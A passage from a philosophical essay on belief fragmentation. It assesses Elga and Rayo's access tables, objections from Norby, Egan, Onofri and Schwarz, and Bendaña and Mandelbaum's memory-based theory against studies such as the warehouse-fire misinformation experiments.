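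Some of the standard examples do not meet this requirement. Egan describes a friend who was watching a movie when the power went out. The friend went upstairs to turn on the computer and check email instead. Egan's explanation is that the friend had the right beliefs about computers and electricity but did not bring them to bear. That is true, but it is hard to see what a fragment adds to the observation that the friend forgot for a moment that computers need power.

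The case of Lucille, who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child but agrees at once that it was Gretl, has the same weakness. Aronowitz disputes Egan's claim that the two questions require exactly the same information. The question containing the name "Gretl" gives Lucille information that the open question doesn't, so it is easier for anyone to answer. If it had contained a wrong name, she might have rejected it by remembering only the first letter of the right one. Lucille must still remember something about the film to answer so confidently, but recalling one fact in response to one cue gives us no reason to talk about a group of beliefs.

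If we know that Lewis is on the train, we can predict where he will point, but we can't explain why he went so long without noticing his mistake. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, a belief and its negation trigger revision when they are in the same fragment but can persist when they are in different ones. Egan similarly thinks that a complete model must specify which evidence each fragment responds to, since new information often changes some fragments and not others. If people reliably correct conflicts within a proposed boundary and overlook conflicts across it, the boundary would help explain why mistakes like Lewis's last, which a list of the places where each fragment is active does not.

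### Believing and going along

A defender of fragmentation who does not know what activates a fragment might settle for a weaker claim, that if you believe *p*, you will behave as if *p* in some circumstances. Norby calls this the modest generalization and argues that it is too weak to tell us what belief is. He gives the counterexample of a listener who goes along with talk of a thief's gold tooth, knowing that the tooth is not gold. Stalnaker calls this attitude acceptance. The listener behaves in some circumstances as if the tooth were gold, so he fits the generalization without having the belief.

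The classical view easily accounts for the listener, because it requires a believer to act on a belief across a wide range of circumstances, and the listener would not. The same requirement prevents the classical view from making sense of Magellan. Norby allows that a fragmentationist might separate belief from acceptance by some further condition, such as how each state must be caused, but he objects that this would overlook an obvious difference in how the two states affect behavior.

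A fragmentationist could, however, describe that difference by saying what makes each state stop guiding behavior. If a police officer asks the listener to describe the thief, he will say that the tooth is not gold. He does not have to go anywhere or be reminded of anything; it is enough that the answer now matters. If someone on the train told Lewis that a life depended on finding north, he would think harder but would probably still point along the tracks. An account that includes these conditions can distinguish the two men, which the modest generalization cannot do.

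Husbands like Sam are a less clear case. Mele's story stipulates that Sam believes Sally is faithful, but a real husband who vouches for his wife at dinner may only be avoiding embarrassment, and might tell a divorce lawyer something different the next morning. We need to rule this out before we assign "my wife is faithful" to one of his fragments. Norby's example is therefore a bigger problem for a fragmentation account of self-deception than for a fragmentation account of confusion about streets.

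### Conditions that fit anything

Stating the conditions under which a fragment is active does not help much if a theorist can choose them after seeing the behavior. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, observes that some way of pairing information with situations will always match what a person does, and that there are even more ways if different situations can also bring out different values. Suppose someone who cares about her health eats a slice of cake. We could say that her belief that cake is unhealthy was inactive, or that the belief was active but her concern for her health was not, and her behavior would fit both accounts equally well.

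Egan gives another reason to allow more freedom, using an example adapted from Stalnaker. Ron plays excellent chess but is terrible at explaining it, and he sometimes gives his classmates sincere, bad advice in the middle of a brilliant game. One set of beliefs must guide his moves while another guides what he says, so we cannot require that a single fragment control everything a person does at a given time. Dropping that requirement makes the theory more realistic, but also easier to fit to any behavior. Egan thinks some patterns of behavior should rule out interpreting a person as guided by beliefs and desires, and he calls the question of how to constrain fragments open and urgent.

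Elga and Rayo cite Norby's paper and respond by limiting how finely a theorist may divide up situations. Their model lists the information available to a person in each kind of situation. They want the kinds to be narrow enough to account for as much of the person's rational behavior as possible, but broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description of it. They take no position on what in the brain produces the pattern.

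In effect, they accept that they are describing what people are disposed to do, but deny that this makes the description worthless. Showing that many different actions are instances of one pattern can be explanatory. This seems right, though "reasonably systematic" is vague, and two theorists could disagree about whether a given model qualifies. The condition at least excludes a fragment invented to explain a single phone call.

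### Using two fragments at once

Johnston agrees with Norby that fragmentationists have not explained how a person can have inconsistent beliefs and act rationally on them, but she is not sure that his objection is fatal. They could try to explain this with research on memory, as the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, an early defender of fragmentation, suggested in the 1980s. But she thinks they would still be making a more basic mistake, because they assume that people use only one fragment in any episode of reasoning.

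Johnston's main example is someone who resolves to quit smoking after several failed attempts. She must decide whether to throw away her cigarettes and whether to promise a friend that she will quit. Her record suggests that she will smoke again, yet it is hard to plan seriously to do something without believing that one will do it. Johnston thinks that the smoker should hold both beliefs and draw on both as she decides, since each comes from a way of thinking that she cannot do without. If she used only one, she would ignore either her history or her ability to control what she does.

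The example is not decisive, because the smoker might think she has a 40 percent chance of succeeding and make her promises accordingly, much as Lynch's patient plans both for dying and for a summer holiday. Johnston mostly sets degrees of belief aside. But if Johnston is right about the smoker, storing two beliefs in separate fragments is not enough to prevent a person from reasoning with both, and a fragmentationist has to explain when separation does prevent this.

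Johnston exempts fragmentationists who define fragments by access, because on their definition, if the smoker uses both beliefs in one episode of reasoning, the beliefs belong to the same fragment. But if using two beliefs together is enough to put them in one fragment, no observation could show a person using two fragments at once. The claim that people use one fragment at a time would then be as trivial as Norby's version of the fragmented belief law.

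### What a defender still has to supply

In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, Murez (2021) warns that both fragments and mental files threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted." Philosophers use the related idea of mental files to explain how someone can think of one man, such as Václav Havel, as a politician and as a playwright without realizing that the politician is the playwright. Despite this warning, Murez defends a model of belief that includes both fragments and files.

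A defender should prefer the risk of refutation to the other danger, because only a theory that makes predictions can be refuted. To make predictions, the defender has to name a condition that we can recognize without looking at the behavior we want to explain, and say which beliefs become available together under that condition. Lewis's case is a promising start, since we can see that he is on the train before he points anywhere.

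Sam's situation, "at home on a late evening", is just as easy to recognize. But we have put only one belief in his second fragment, that Sally is having an affair, and we put it there to explain his checking. If the fragment is real, other beliefs should become available with it, perhaps that his friend was right about Mr. Jones and that Sally's excuses are lies. Those beliefs should affect what he does at home besides phoning her office.

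## How do stated access conditions make fragmentation testable?

A defender of fragmentation has to specify what information is available to guide a person's behavior in different circumstances or tasks. Elga and Rayo's model does this with an access table, which lists these access conditions (they call them "elicitation conditions") and the information available in each. Whether such a table could turn out to be wrong about someone depends mostly on how finely it divides the conditions.

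### Jack and his neighbor

Their simplest example is Jack, who has a neighbor he seldom sees. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans, scratches his head and mutters that he knows this, but he can't produce the name. (Language models often show a similar one-way pattern, which researchers call the reversal curse.) Jack's access table begins like this:

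| Access condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Someone gives Jack a name and asks for the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Someone gives Jack an apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

We need the left-hand column to explain why Jack can answer one question but not the other. If we say only that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't believe it, we should expect him to answer neither. We could say instead that he acquires the belief when someone mentions her name, but Elga and Rayo ask what it was about Jack beforehand that made this so easy. The natural answer is that he had a memory which her name could revive and her apartment number could not, and this again specifies which cue gives him access to the information, as the left-hand column does.

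To get from the table to behavior, Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, put a set of probabilities in each row. A person in condition *c* should then choose the action with the highest expected utility according to row *c*. In a simple form, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU_c(a) = Σ_s P_c(s) × U(a, s)

where P_c(s) is the probability that row *c* gives to a possible state of the world *s*, and U(a, s) is how much the person would value the result of doing *a* in that state.

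Suppose Jack is standing outside 23-H and wants to call a greeting through the door. Using the right name is worth 1 to him, a wrong name is worth −2, and a plain "hello" is worth 0. (The numbers are invented.) In the second condition, the name "Beatrice" has a probability of, say, 1 percent. Calling "Beatrice" then has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.97, so he says hello. If he could use what he knows in the first condition, the probability would be about 99 percent, the expected utility would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, and he would call her by name. His values are the same in both calculations. The rule gives the rational choice for Jack, and it also predicts his choice if he does use the information in each row to get what he wants.

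The 1 percent does not mean that Jack doubts that his neighbor's name is Beatrice. Elga and Rayo reject defining belief as high probability in some row, because that would absurdly imply that Jack believes her name is not Beatrice. They would say that someone has a belief when the whole table predicts enough of the behavior we ordinarily expect from a person who has it. This is stricter than Lewis's rule, under which he believed whatever was true according to at least one fragment. It makes dual belief harder to establish, because a single row containing "Sally is having an affair" would not be enough to show that Sam believes it.

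### Why one inconsistent set of beliefs is not enough

As we saw, Egan rejects the proposal that Lewis has a single, inconsistent set of beliefs rather than separate fragments. An example from Elga and Rayo shows that the problem with this proposal also arises for other people. A witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of lineups, but when she works with a police artist, she just as confidently produces a sketch of a man with a fat, beardless face.

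If we say that she believes the culprit had a beard, we wrongly predict her sketch, and if we say that she believes he had none, we wrongly predict what she does in the lineups. If she were unsure, we would expect her to hesitate, but she doesn't. Suppose instead that she holds both beliefs in one inconsistent set. To predict what she does, we would have to work out how someone would act if she took the culprit both to have a beard and not to have one. Egan points out that it is very unclear which actions would satisfy a person's desires if *p* and not-*p* were both true. The inconsistent set contains the right beliefs but gives us no reason to expect a beard in the lineups and none in the sketch.

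Egan mostly avoids the reply that the witness changes her mind between the lineup and the artist by considering what a person is disposed to do at a single time. Even while she is sitting at home, not thinking about the crime, she would pick a bearded man from the lineup and help the artist sketch a beardless one. If she does change her mind between the tasks, with no new evidence and always in the same direction, the explanation will have to mention the tasks.

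Having two fragments doesn't by itself explain what the first witness does. Elga and Rayo imagine a second witness who picks beardless men and sketches bearded ones. Both witnesses have the same two beliefs in the same two fragments, but they do opposite things because they access those fragments under different conditions.

As Egan acknowledges, a defender of unified belief has one reply left, which is to explain part of the behavior by the person's beliefs and the rest by something else. This is plausible for some witnesses, who may recognize faces well but describe them badly. It is much less plausible for Lewis, who used the same ability to find north on the street and on the train.

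### What Elga and Rayo leave open

The table doesn't explain why Jack can't recall the name, and Elga and Rayo leave this out on purpose. They compare their position to ordinary decision theory, in which we can say that someone gives rain a probability of one third without supposing that her brain contains a sentence about rain with "1/3" attached to it. Likewise, the information in a row of an access table may not exist anywhere until the person needs it. They borrow an analogy from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on the spot.

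Elga and Rayo gain a way to compare very different minds. In a bar full of aliens, like the cantina in *Star Wars*, two drinkers might have the same information available for the same purpose even though their minds work in completely different ways. Elga and Rayo call information a "common currency" for such comparisons. They consider how human minds are built a tremendously important question, but a separate one.

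This division of labor is reasonable, but it limits how a theorist can justify a row. If they can't appeal to anything in the brain, they have to justify the row by how well the whole table describes what the person does.

### Enough rows will fit anyone

As Egan observed, some pairing of information with situations will always match what a person does. Elga and Rayo themselves warn that if its conditions are too fine-grained, an access table might become "a mere listing of overly specific dispositions." Norby's objection would be correct about such a table.

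Elga and Rayo require access conditions to be fine enough to cover a person's rational behavior but coarse enough to stay systematic. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet, and nothing settles how to trade them off. For example, nothing settles how many odd answers we should tolerate to avoid adding a row to the access table.

Egan describes two possible sources of tighter limits. The first is the architecture of the mind. If fragments have to match real structures in memory, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum require, a theorist can't add one whenever it is convenient. The second, which Elga and Rayo rely on, is the set of general standards we use to interpret anyone's behavior as the product of beliefs and desires.

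Another option is to define the access conditions by the decision the person faces. Hoek (2022) argues in *Questions in Action* that we face a question in every choice, and that beliefs guide the choice according to the questions they address. If we can identify the question before the person chooses, we can't adjust the conditions afterward. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal object in *Idle Questions* that Hoek ties belief to action too rigidly.

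### Thirty-two entries instead of 120

An invented example shows how a coarse table could be wrong. Tom grew up in a small town, left at eighteen and came back at forty to drive a bus. While he was away, the post office moved off the main square, the old bridge closed to cars, the cinema shut, and three other things changed. A researcher asks Tom six yes-or-no questions about the town as it is now, one for each change. She asks all six in each of twenty situations, including his bus route, the depot, his mother's kitchen and a school reunion.

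A complete list of what Tom would say has 20 × 6 = 120 entries. Suppose his answers follow only two patterns. In twelve situations he gets all six questions right, and in the other eight he describes the town of his boyhood. We can then describe him with two fragments of six answers each, plus an entry for which fragment is active in each of the 20 situations, for a total of 12 + 20 = 32 entries.

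If we gave Tom a separate fragment for each situation, the table would need 120 answers and 20 assignments, or 140 entries. It would fit any set of answers, and it would be longer than the list it was supposed to explain. A two-fragment table is far more restrictive. Of the 2^120 possible ways to answer the 120 questions, at most 2^32, or fewer than one in 10^26, fit some two-fragment table.

The better test is a situation that the researcher did not use to build the table. She meets Tom in a dentist's waiting room and asks whether the post office is on the square. He says yes. Since the two fragments differ on this question, she can tell from his answer which one is active and predict his other five answers. There are 32 ways to answer five yes-or-no questions, and the table allows only one. If Tom then says that the cinema has closed, the table is wrong about him.

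One mixed set of answers would not settle the matter, because people make slips. If Tom slips on one answer in twenty, all six answers should still match the same fragment about 74 percent of the time. If each answer varied independently, like a coin toss, they would do so about 3 percent of the time. The researcher could easily tell these two cases apart by testing Tom in a series of new situations. If his answers didn't fit, she could add a third fragment, bringing the table to 38 entries, but she would then have to predict his answers in the next new situation with three patterns instead of two. If she has to keep adding fragments, she is again only listing his answers.

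Two details of the example matter for real tests. First, the fragments disagree on all six questions. A question on which they agree doesn't test anything, since a theory with a single set of beliefs would predict the same answer. Second, none of the six answers follows from the others. Lewis's beliefs are less useful because one follows from the others. If he has in mind that the street runs east-west and that the railroad is parallel to it, he can work out which way the railroad runs, so his giving both answers together is no sign that he stores them together. Similarly, anyone who thinks that Sally is having an affair can infer that her excuses are lies. Sam's case would be better evidence if, on his suspicious evenings, he also remembered something unrelated that he had noticed on earlier suspicious evenings, such as the color of a neighbor's new car.

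With only the table, the researcher has to hear one of Tom's answers in the waiting room before she can predict the rest. She might find a rule behind the twenty assignments, for example that Tom describes the old town whenever he is with people who knew him as a boy. She could then predict all six answers before he spoke, and the rule would replace most of the twenty assignments.

### Doing two things at once

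So far, each situation has had one active fragment. That is too simple for Egan's chess player, Ron, who gives terrible advice while he plays brilliantly. An access condition that covers Ron has to include what he is doing with the information as well as where he is.

Elga and Rayo's tables allow for this, and two of their examples are real. In one, brain damage left a patient known as D.F. unable to describe the angle of a slot or demonstrate it with her hand, but when she reached out to post a card through the slot, she turned the card to the correct angle. In the other, competent cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, but most of them describe the opposite when they explain how to turn. D.F. lacks information about the angle when she tries to describe or demonstrate it, whereas the cyclists use contrary information when they ride and when they explain.

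Tom might likewise drive around the closed bridge while telling a passenger that it is open. If the researcher recorded both what he said and what he did about each of the six changes, she would have 240 dispositions. She would need 40 assignments instead of 20, and the table would grow from 32 entries to 52. The table would still be much shorter than a list of the dispositions, but only because speech and action count as two broad kinds of behavior. If every kind of remark and every turn of the steering wheel had its own assignment, that advantage would disappear.

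### What new evidence changes

A table describes a person at one time, but people learn, so Egan wants a model to specify which evidence changes which fragment. If all evidence changed every fragment, it would be hard to see how fragments could form or last.

Suppose Tom's old-town fragment assigns a 99 percent probability to the post office being on the square, and his new-town fragment assigns 1 percent. He then gets evidence that is 100 times more likely if the post office has moved. If the evidence reaches both fragments, the old-town probability falls to about 50 percent. A second, equally strong piece of evidence lowers it to about 1 percent, and the fragments no longer disagree. If Tom drove past the new post office every day and both fragments received that evidence, they would agree within a week. So if he still has two fragments, much of what he sees must be reaching only one of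 them.

Elga and Rayo do give a rule for updating, but it covers only what people learn by working out the logic of a sentence. In their example, Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson can pay £5 for a bet that will return £100 if a certain complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, though Watson can't see this immediately. He considers it one part at a time, and at each step the rule updates every row of his table with what he has just understood. By the end, the sentence has a probability of zero in every row, and he declines the bet. Egan objects that updating every row is "super demanding," because Watson needs the insight only in the row he is using to decide. Elga and Rayo call their rule a toy model and concede that a more general one would probably have to leave some rows without the new information.

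This apparent gap in the theory offers another way to test it. Suppose Tom's mother tells him in her kitchen that the library has just closed. If the eight situations in which he describes the old town belong together, he should also know about the library in the other seven. If he knows it only in the kitchen, the eight situations are not a group, at least for learning. If he knows it in all twenty, nothing keeps news he hears in the kitchen out of the other fragment. A list of his 120 answers would give us no reason to expect one of these results over the others.

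### Is the mind divided, or just slow?

Onofri (2025), in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, proposes that people can have a single, undivided stock of information and still fail to use it, because they can't process it in time. Onofri imagines a machine that receives two logical formulas and applies a rule to the first. If this produces the second before time runs out, the machine reports that the first entails the second. Without any switching between fragments, the machine might report that A entails B and that B entails C, but not that A entails C, because that derivation is longer and time runs out.

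The philosophers Bjerring and Tang argued before Onofri that Elga and Rayo's model has trouble with a person who behaves like this. The probabilities in each row of the table have to be coherent, so if a row makes A no more probable than B, and B no more probable than C, it also makes A no more probable than C. The table therefore implies that wherever someone can use both of the short steps, she can also use the long one, but people often can't.

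Onofri makes a similar complaint about Lewis. In the fragment that Lewis uses while he is on Nassau Street, the street runs east-west and the railroad is parallel to it. If we stopped him there and asked which way the trains go, he should therefore say east-west. Onofri thinks he might say north-south because he hadn't drawn that conclusion, but grants that we don't know what the real Lewis would have said. We could still ask someone like him, and if that person answered "north-south", the model with two coherent maps would be false of them. Onofri couldn't make this objection if access tables fitted everything.

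A defender could keep the view despite that result by no longer requiring that people draw the consequences of what is in a fragment. Tom's fragments, for example, are just groups of answers. Onofri's definition also includes access conditions, since it says that a system has access to information in a certain condition and for the purpose of a certain behavior. Jack's table is organized the same way. The disagreement is about what explains the entries in the table. If Lewis is slow to process what he knows, a few quiet minutes with a pencil should help him wherever he is. If his beliefs are fragmented, moving him from the street to the train should change his answer even when he has plenty of time.

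Onofri does not yet offer an account of how people process information and says that developing one will take empirical work. Until someone does that work, it is as easy to explain a failure after the fact by saying that the person ran out of processing power as by saying that a fragment was inactive.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), finds fragmentation more promising than some of its rivals but calls it "a crude simplification." He describes making a poor chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. He knew every fact he needed to foresee this, and if someone had taken him through the moves, he would have learned nothing new. People like him can easily combine two or three such facts and act on the result, but they fail when they have to combine seven or eight. The fragmentation models he knows of don't account for this difference. He suspects the difficulty is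 often in finding information and converting it into the form a task requires.

Counting the entries in an access table supports Schwarz. Suppose that a player can combine any three of eight facts but never four. Each of the 56 possible groups of three would need its own fragment. It would be absurd to posit 56 fragments when we could just say that he can handle three facts at a time. But Lewis had only three beliefs to combine, and he easily saw the conflict once he did. We should suspect a processing limit when failures increase with the number of facts or steps. An access table is more useful when failures depend on where someone is or what he is doing.

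### Does a table explain or only compress?

Elga and Rayo make the modest claim that a table explains behavior by revealing a pattern in it. Doctors can similarly notice that a certain fever, rash and cough tend to occur together long before anyone finds the virus. When a patient has the fever and the rash, they can expect the cough. They don't yet know what causes the illness, and it may turn out to be two illnesses, but they have learned something that was not in any one patient's chart.

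Tom's table would be informative in the same way. It would specify what he would have said about the bridge if asked at the dentist's, and it could be wrong. This answers the charge that naming a fragment only repeats what the person did, but it doesn't show that Tom's mind contains two of anything. Elga and Rayo allow for two attitudes toward such tables. We might treat a table as a useful model and ask only whether it works, in which case two quite different tables could be equally good. Or we might hold that one table is the correct one for Tom, in which case we would need some way to choose between tables that fit his answers equally well.

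On either view, the table's only explanation for why Tom puts the post office back on the square in his mother's kitchen is that the kitchen goes with the reunion and not with the bus. We would have to study his memory to find out why it does.

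## Does human memory keep beliefs in separate groups?

Elga and Rayo don't explain how Tom's memory works. Bendaña and Mandelbaum try to, treating fragments as real structures in memory. On their view, Tom remembers the old post office when he is in his mother's kitchen because his memory stores what he learned in that kitchen as a boy separately from what he has learned on the bus.

### One web or many fragments

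Bendaña and Mandelbaum contrast their theory with the "web of belief," an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine. In a web, all of a person's beliefs form one network and guide thought together. They don't much mind whether any philosopher has accepted every part of this picture, because they think that many models of the mind assume it. Each view has five theses:

| Issue | Web of belief | Fragmentation |
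|---|---|---|
| Storage | All beliefs are in one database | Beliefs are in separate data structures, and the mind can open one without the others |
| Conflict | When one belief changes, all the others adjust to stay consistent | A conflict within a fragment starts a revision, but a conflict between fragments need not |
| Revision | Revision depends on the person's beliefs as a whole | Revision normally takes place in one fragment at a time |
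| Copies | No belief has a duplicate | Several fragments may contain copies of the same belief |
| Resistance | The more other changes a revision would require, the less likely it is | The beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to revise |

If belief forms a web, people who learn something new should normally revise any beliefs that conflict with it, and an irrelevant change of surroundings should not affect what they recall. If belief is fragmented, people should hold many inconsistent beliefs, and moving to another room may change their answers.

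The two views also differ on which beliefs are hardest to change. On the web view, these should be truths of logic and arithmetic, because so many other beliefs depend on them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect them to be beliefs about oneself, which sounds right. People will take a mathematician's word that 2 + 2 does not equal 4 in some exotic algebra, but hardly anyone will take a psychologist's word that they are stupid. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the belief "I am smart" is copied in many fragments. But nobody has counted the copies, and Mele could explain the same resistance to change by people's desire to think well of themselves.

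The predictions about conflict and surroundings are easier to test, but the results bear mostly on the web, an extreme view. If cues retrieve memories one at a time, as Norby suggested, people will also hold inconsistent beliefs and recall different things in different rooms. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suspect that the truth lies between the web and their own theory. To support fragments in particular, an experiment has to show that beliefs become available in groups.

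### Which fragment opens

In this theory, each fragment has a heading, usually the person's concept of a place. Someone who visits a new cafe, Bar Bert, opens a new fragment, and whatever she learns there goes into it, even if it has nothing to do with the cafe. If she learns the word "pusillanimous" at Bar Bert, a reminder of the cafe should later help her recall what it means. She can also copy information that matters to her into a fragment of its own. If she would like to see warblers and hears at Bar Bert that they pass through New York in May, she may copy that fact into a fragment headed "warblers."

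If she later wonders when the warblers come, the search starts in the fragment that her present surroundings have activated. If the answer isn't there, the search moves to a fragment headed "warblers." If she has no such fragment, it moves to one headed by something else she has noticed or is thinking about, such as trees or New York. Failing that, it goes back to a fragment she used very recently, and lastly to the largest fragment, the one with the most links between beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum call the last four rules the headings, secondary property, recency and size principles.

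Because the search goes by the fragments' headings and not their contents, it can miss relevant information. Suppose a woman's friend tells her several things about Bar Bert while they are at Cafe Cat, and she stores them in her Cafe Cat fragment. When someone later mentions Bar Bert, her Bar Bert fragment opens, even if the Cafe Cat fragment contains more information about the bar. Taken strictly, this means that she might hear at Cafe Cat that Bar Bert has burned down and still agree to meet there the next day. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can reply that she would have copied such important news into another fragment. That is plausible, but unless we know beforehand what she considers important, the theory fits whether or not she remembers the fire.

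Under these rules, Tom also shouldn't have the two fragments we gave him. He should have one for the kitchen, another for his old school and so on, each with its own partial record of the town. News about the library that he hears in the kitchen should then be recorded only in the kitchen fragment. Tom would use the same fragment in the kitchen and at the reunion only if both settings opened one with a broader heading, such as "my childhood." The theory allows this, since any concept can become a heading if it matters enough to the person, but we would need evidence of that heading besides Tom's answers.

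Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that a conflict between beliefs in an active fragment causes discomfort, and that the lasting remedy is to give up one of the beliefs or move it to another fragment. They also propose that if a reminder activates two fragments that conflict, the fragments merge, and the weaker belief is given up or moved to another fragment. This would explain why Lewis corrected his map of Princeton as soon as he considered his beliefs together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that merging is speculative. Their evidence for it is that people who have changed their minds tend to think they held their new opinion all along.

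### The warehouse fire

In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 undergraduates a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. In the fifth message, two of the three groups read that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. One of these groups learned from the next message that the closet had been empty, and the other from the twelfth. The control group read from the start that the closet was empty. After writing a summary and spending ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered ten factual questions and ten that required them to draw conclusions, such as why the fire was so intense.

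Everyone who read the late correction remembered it, as did 90.9 percent of those who read the early one. Yet the two groups gave an average of 3.5 and 4.0 answers consistent with a closet full of carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 1.3 in the control group. Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that in a fuller version of the study, published in 1994, 90 percent of the people who saw the correction still referred to the paint or gas. One of them, when asked why the fire spread so quickly, wrote, "Oil fires are hard to put out."

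This looks like an integration failure, in which information in one fragment does not correct information in another. It is less clear that there were two fragments. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the students put the false report in a fragment about the causes of the fire and the correction in a different one. But the correction mentioned the paint and gas by name, so reading it should have activated both fragments and made them merge. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could answer that merging only moved the false report to another fragment, where the students retrieved it when answering a later question. In that case, their theory is compatible with the correction either working or failing.

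A follow-up casts doubt on the proposed division between questions about causes and other questions. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) also asked 61 students what was responsible for the fire. Only 13.1 percent named the paint and gas, while the rest gave causes such as faulty wiring and arson or wrote nothing. Some of these students had never read a correction, so the low figure does not show that corrections work. But "What was responsible for the fire?" is as much a question about causes as "What could have caused the explosions?", so both should have activated a fragment about causes.

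The same experiment points to a simpler explanation, which is that students kept relying on the paint and gas because they had no better explanation for the oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes described in the booklet. One group read only that a store across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Most of these students remembered what the store sold, but on average they gave 1.13 answers involving such materials, compared with 3.40 among students who had read about the closet and then the correction. In a second experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert gave some of them a new explanation along with the correction: firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags. This reduced the average number of answers involving paint and gas from 4.14 to 2.60.

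Some of the students may have suspected that the correction was wrong, since an empty closet would not produce oily smoke. A student who was 70 percent confident in the correction could report it accurately and still mention burning paint when asked about the fumes, just as Sam can vouch for Sally and still phone her office.

The effect itself has held up, though it may be smaller than it first appeared. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, people divided ten points among four possible answers. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers involving paint and gas. The controls gave 15.8, about what an even split would give. The standardized difference between the groups was 0.69, less than half the 1.52 in the original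 study.

Laurent and colleagues also discuss an earlier online version in which the control group never read the original report but did read the correction, which mentioned paint and gas. This group brought up paint and gas about as often as people who had read both texts. They can't have been relying on a false report stored in a separate fragment, because they had never read one. Laurent and colleagues favor the explanation that a question about toxic fumes automatically brings paint to mind, and that people then have to retrieve the correction to suppress it. This would also explain why detailed advance warnings only reduced the effect in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010).

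Laurent's explanation needs only two competing memories. To show that the false report belonged to a larger group, researchers could ask about an unrelated detail that students had read with it. In one version of the booklet, for example, the message about the paint arrived at 4:30 in the morning. If students who had just blamed burning paint were unusually good at recalling the time, more than one memory would have come back.

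### Statements that people know to be false

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also rely on a theory of automatic belief, which they trace to experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. According to this theory, people initially believe every statement they understand, and distraction can keep them from making the effort to reject one. If so, distracted people should acquire many inconsistent beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum consider this the best available theory but concede that it is controversial. In 2005, the psychologist Uri Hasson and colleagues found that interrupting people did not have the expected effect when it was informative to learn that a statement was false. Even if the theory is true, it concerns how people acquire inconsistent beliefs, not whether they store them in groups.

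The psychologist Lisa Fazio and colleagues found a better example of integration failure in their work on repetition, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum also describe. People who had read that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots were later more inclined to think so, even if they could correctly answer a question asking what the skirt is called. They could use what they knew to answer the question, but it did not fully correct their judgment of the familiar sentence. This case is harder to explain by doubt than the warehouse fire, because nothing else in the experiment suggested that Scots wear saris. Still, it involves only one fact and one sentence, which are no more of a group than Jack's one-way memory for his neighbor's name.

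### Going back to the first room

Suppose a dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, experimenters ring the bell without feeding the dog until it stops salivating at the sound. When they return it to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. Psychologists call this renewal. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, it also occurs in people, and it can happen even after as many as 160 trials of unlearning. They explain that the fragment from the first room was inactive while the dog was in the second, so the unlearning did not affect it.

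But the dog may have learned that the bell brings food in the first room and not in the second, which is both true and consistent. Bendaña and Mandelbaum come close to this when they treat the association as a relation between a bell, food and a context. Once we include the context, there are no conflicting beliefs for a boundary to keep apart.

The response can also return after the dog has waited for a while in the same place. Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat the passage of time as another change of context. This is less convincing, because the dog has not gone back to the time when it first learned about the bell. The recency principle, if it applied, would also favor the wrong fragment, because the one from the second room is more recent.

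In a more informative experiment, the experimenters would teach an animal several unrelated things in the first room, reverse all of them in the second, and test the animal in a third. If the old responses returned together or not at all, we would have some evidence that they form a group, which an experiment with a single bell can't provide.

### Two guesses from one person

The average of many people's guesses is often better than a typical guess, because their errors partly cancel. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found a similar effect within one person. They asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then had them guess again without warning, immediately or three weeks later. Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either alone, although second guesses tended to be worse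 than first guesses. Averaging helped more when the second guess came three weeks later.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that the two guesses drew on different fragments, with different sources of error. They reason that if people had used everything they knew the first time, a second guess could only have added noise.

That depends on where the noise enters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everything someone knows about airports points to 40 percent, that the true figure is 30 percent, and that each guess varies randomly around 40 with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected squared error of one guess is 10² + 10² = 200. Averaging two guesses doesn't change the shared error but halves the random part, so the expected squared error falls to 10² + 10²/2 = 150, even though both guesses came from one store of information. If the second guess had a standard deviation of 15 points,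 the average would have an expected squared error of about 181, which is still lower than that of the first guess alone.

The experiment rules out one simple version of the web, in which the first guess is the best that the person's information allows and the second is the same guess with noise added. In the example, the expected squared error would then be 100 for the first guess and 125 for the average of the two, so averaging would make the estimate worse. But the result can be explained without fragments. People may consult a slightly different sample of their memories each time, and after three weeks the first guess has less influence on the second. The experimenters had also asked people not to repeat their first answer.

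To find a group here, we would need to ask people many unrelated questions on each occasion. The case for a fragment would be much stronger if errors on some of those questions rose and fell together because the answers drew on what people had learned in one place.

### Two lists of objects

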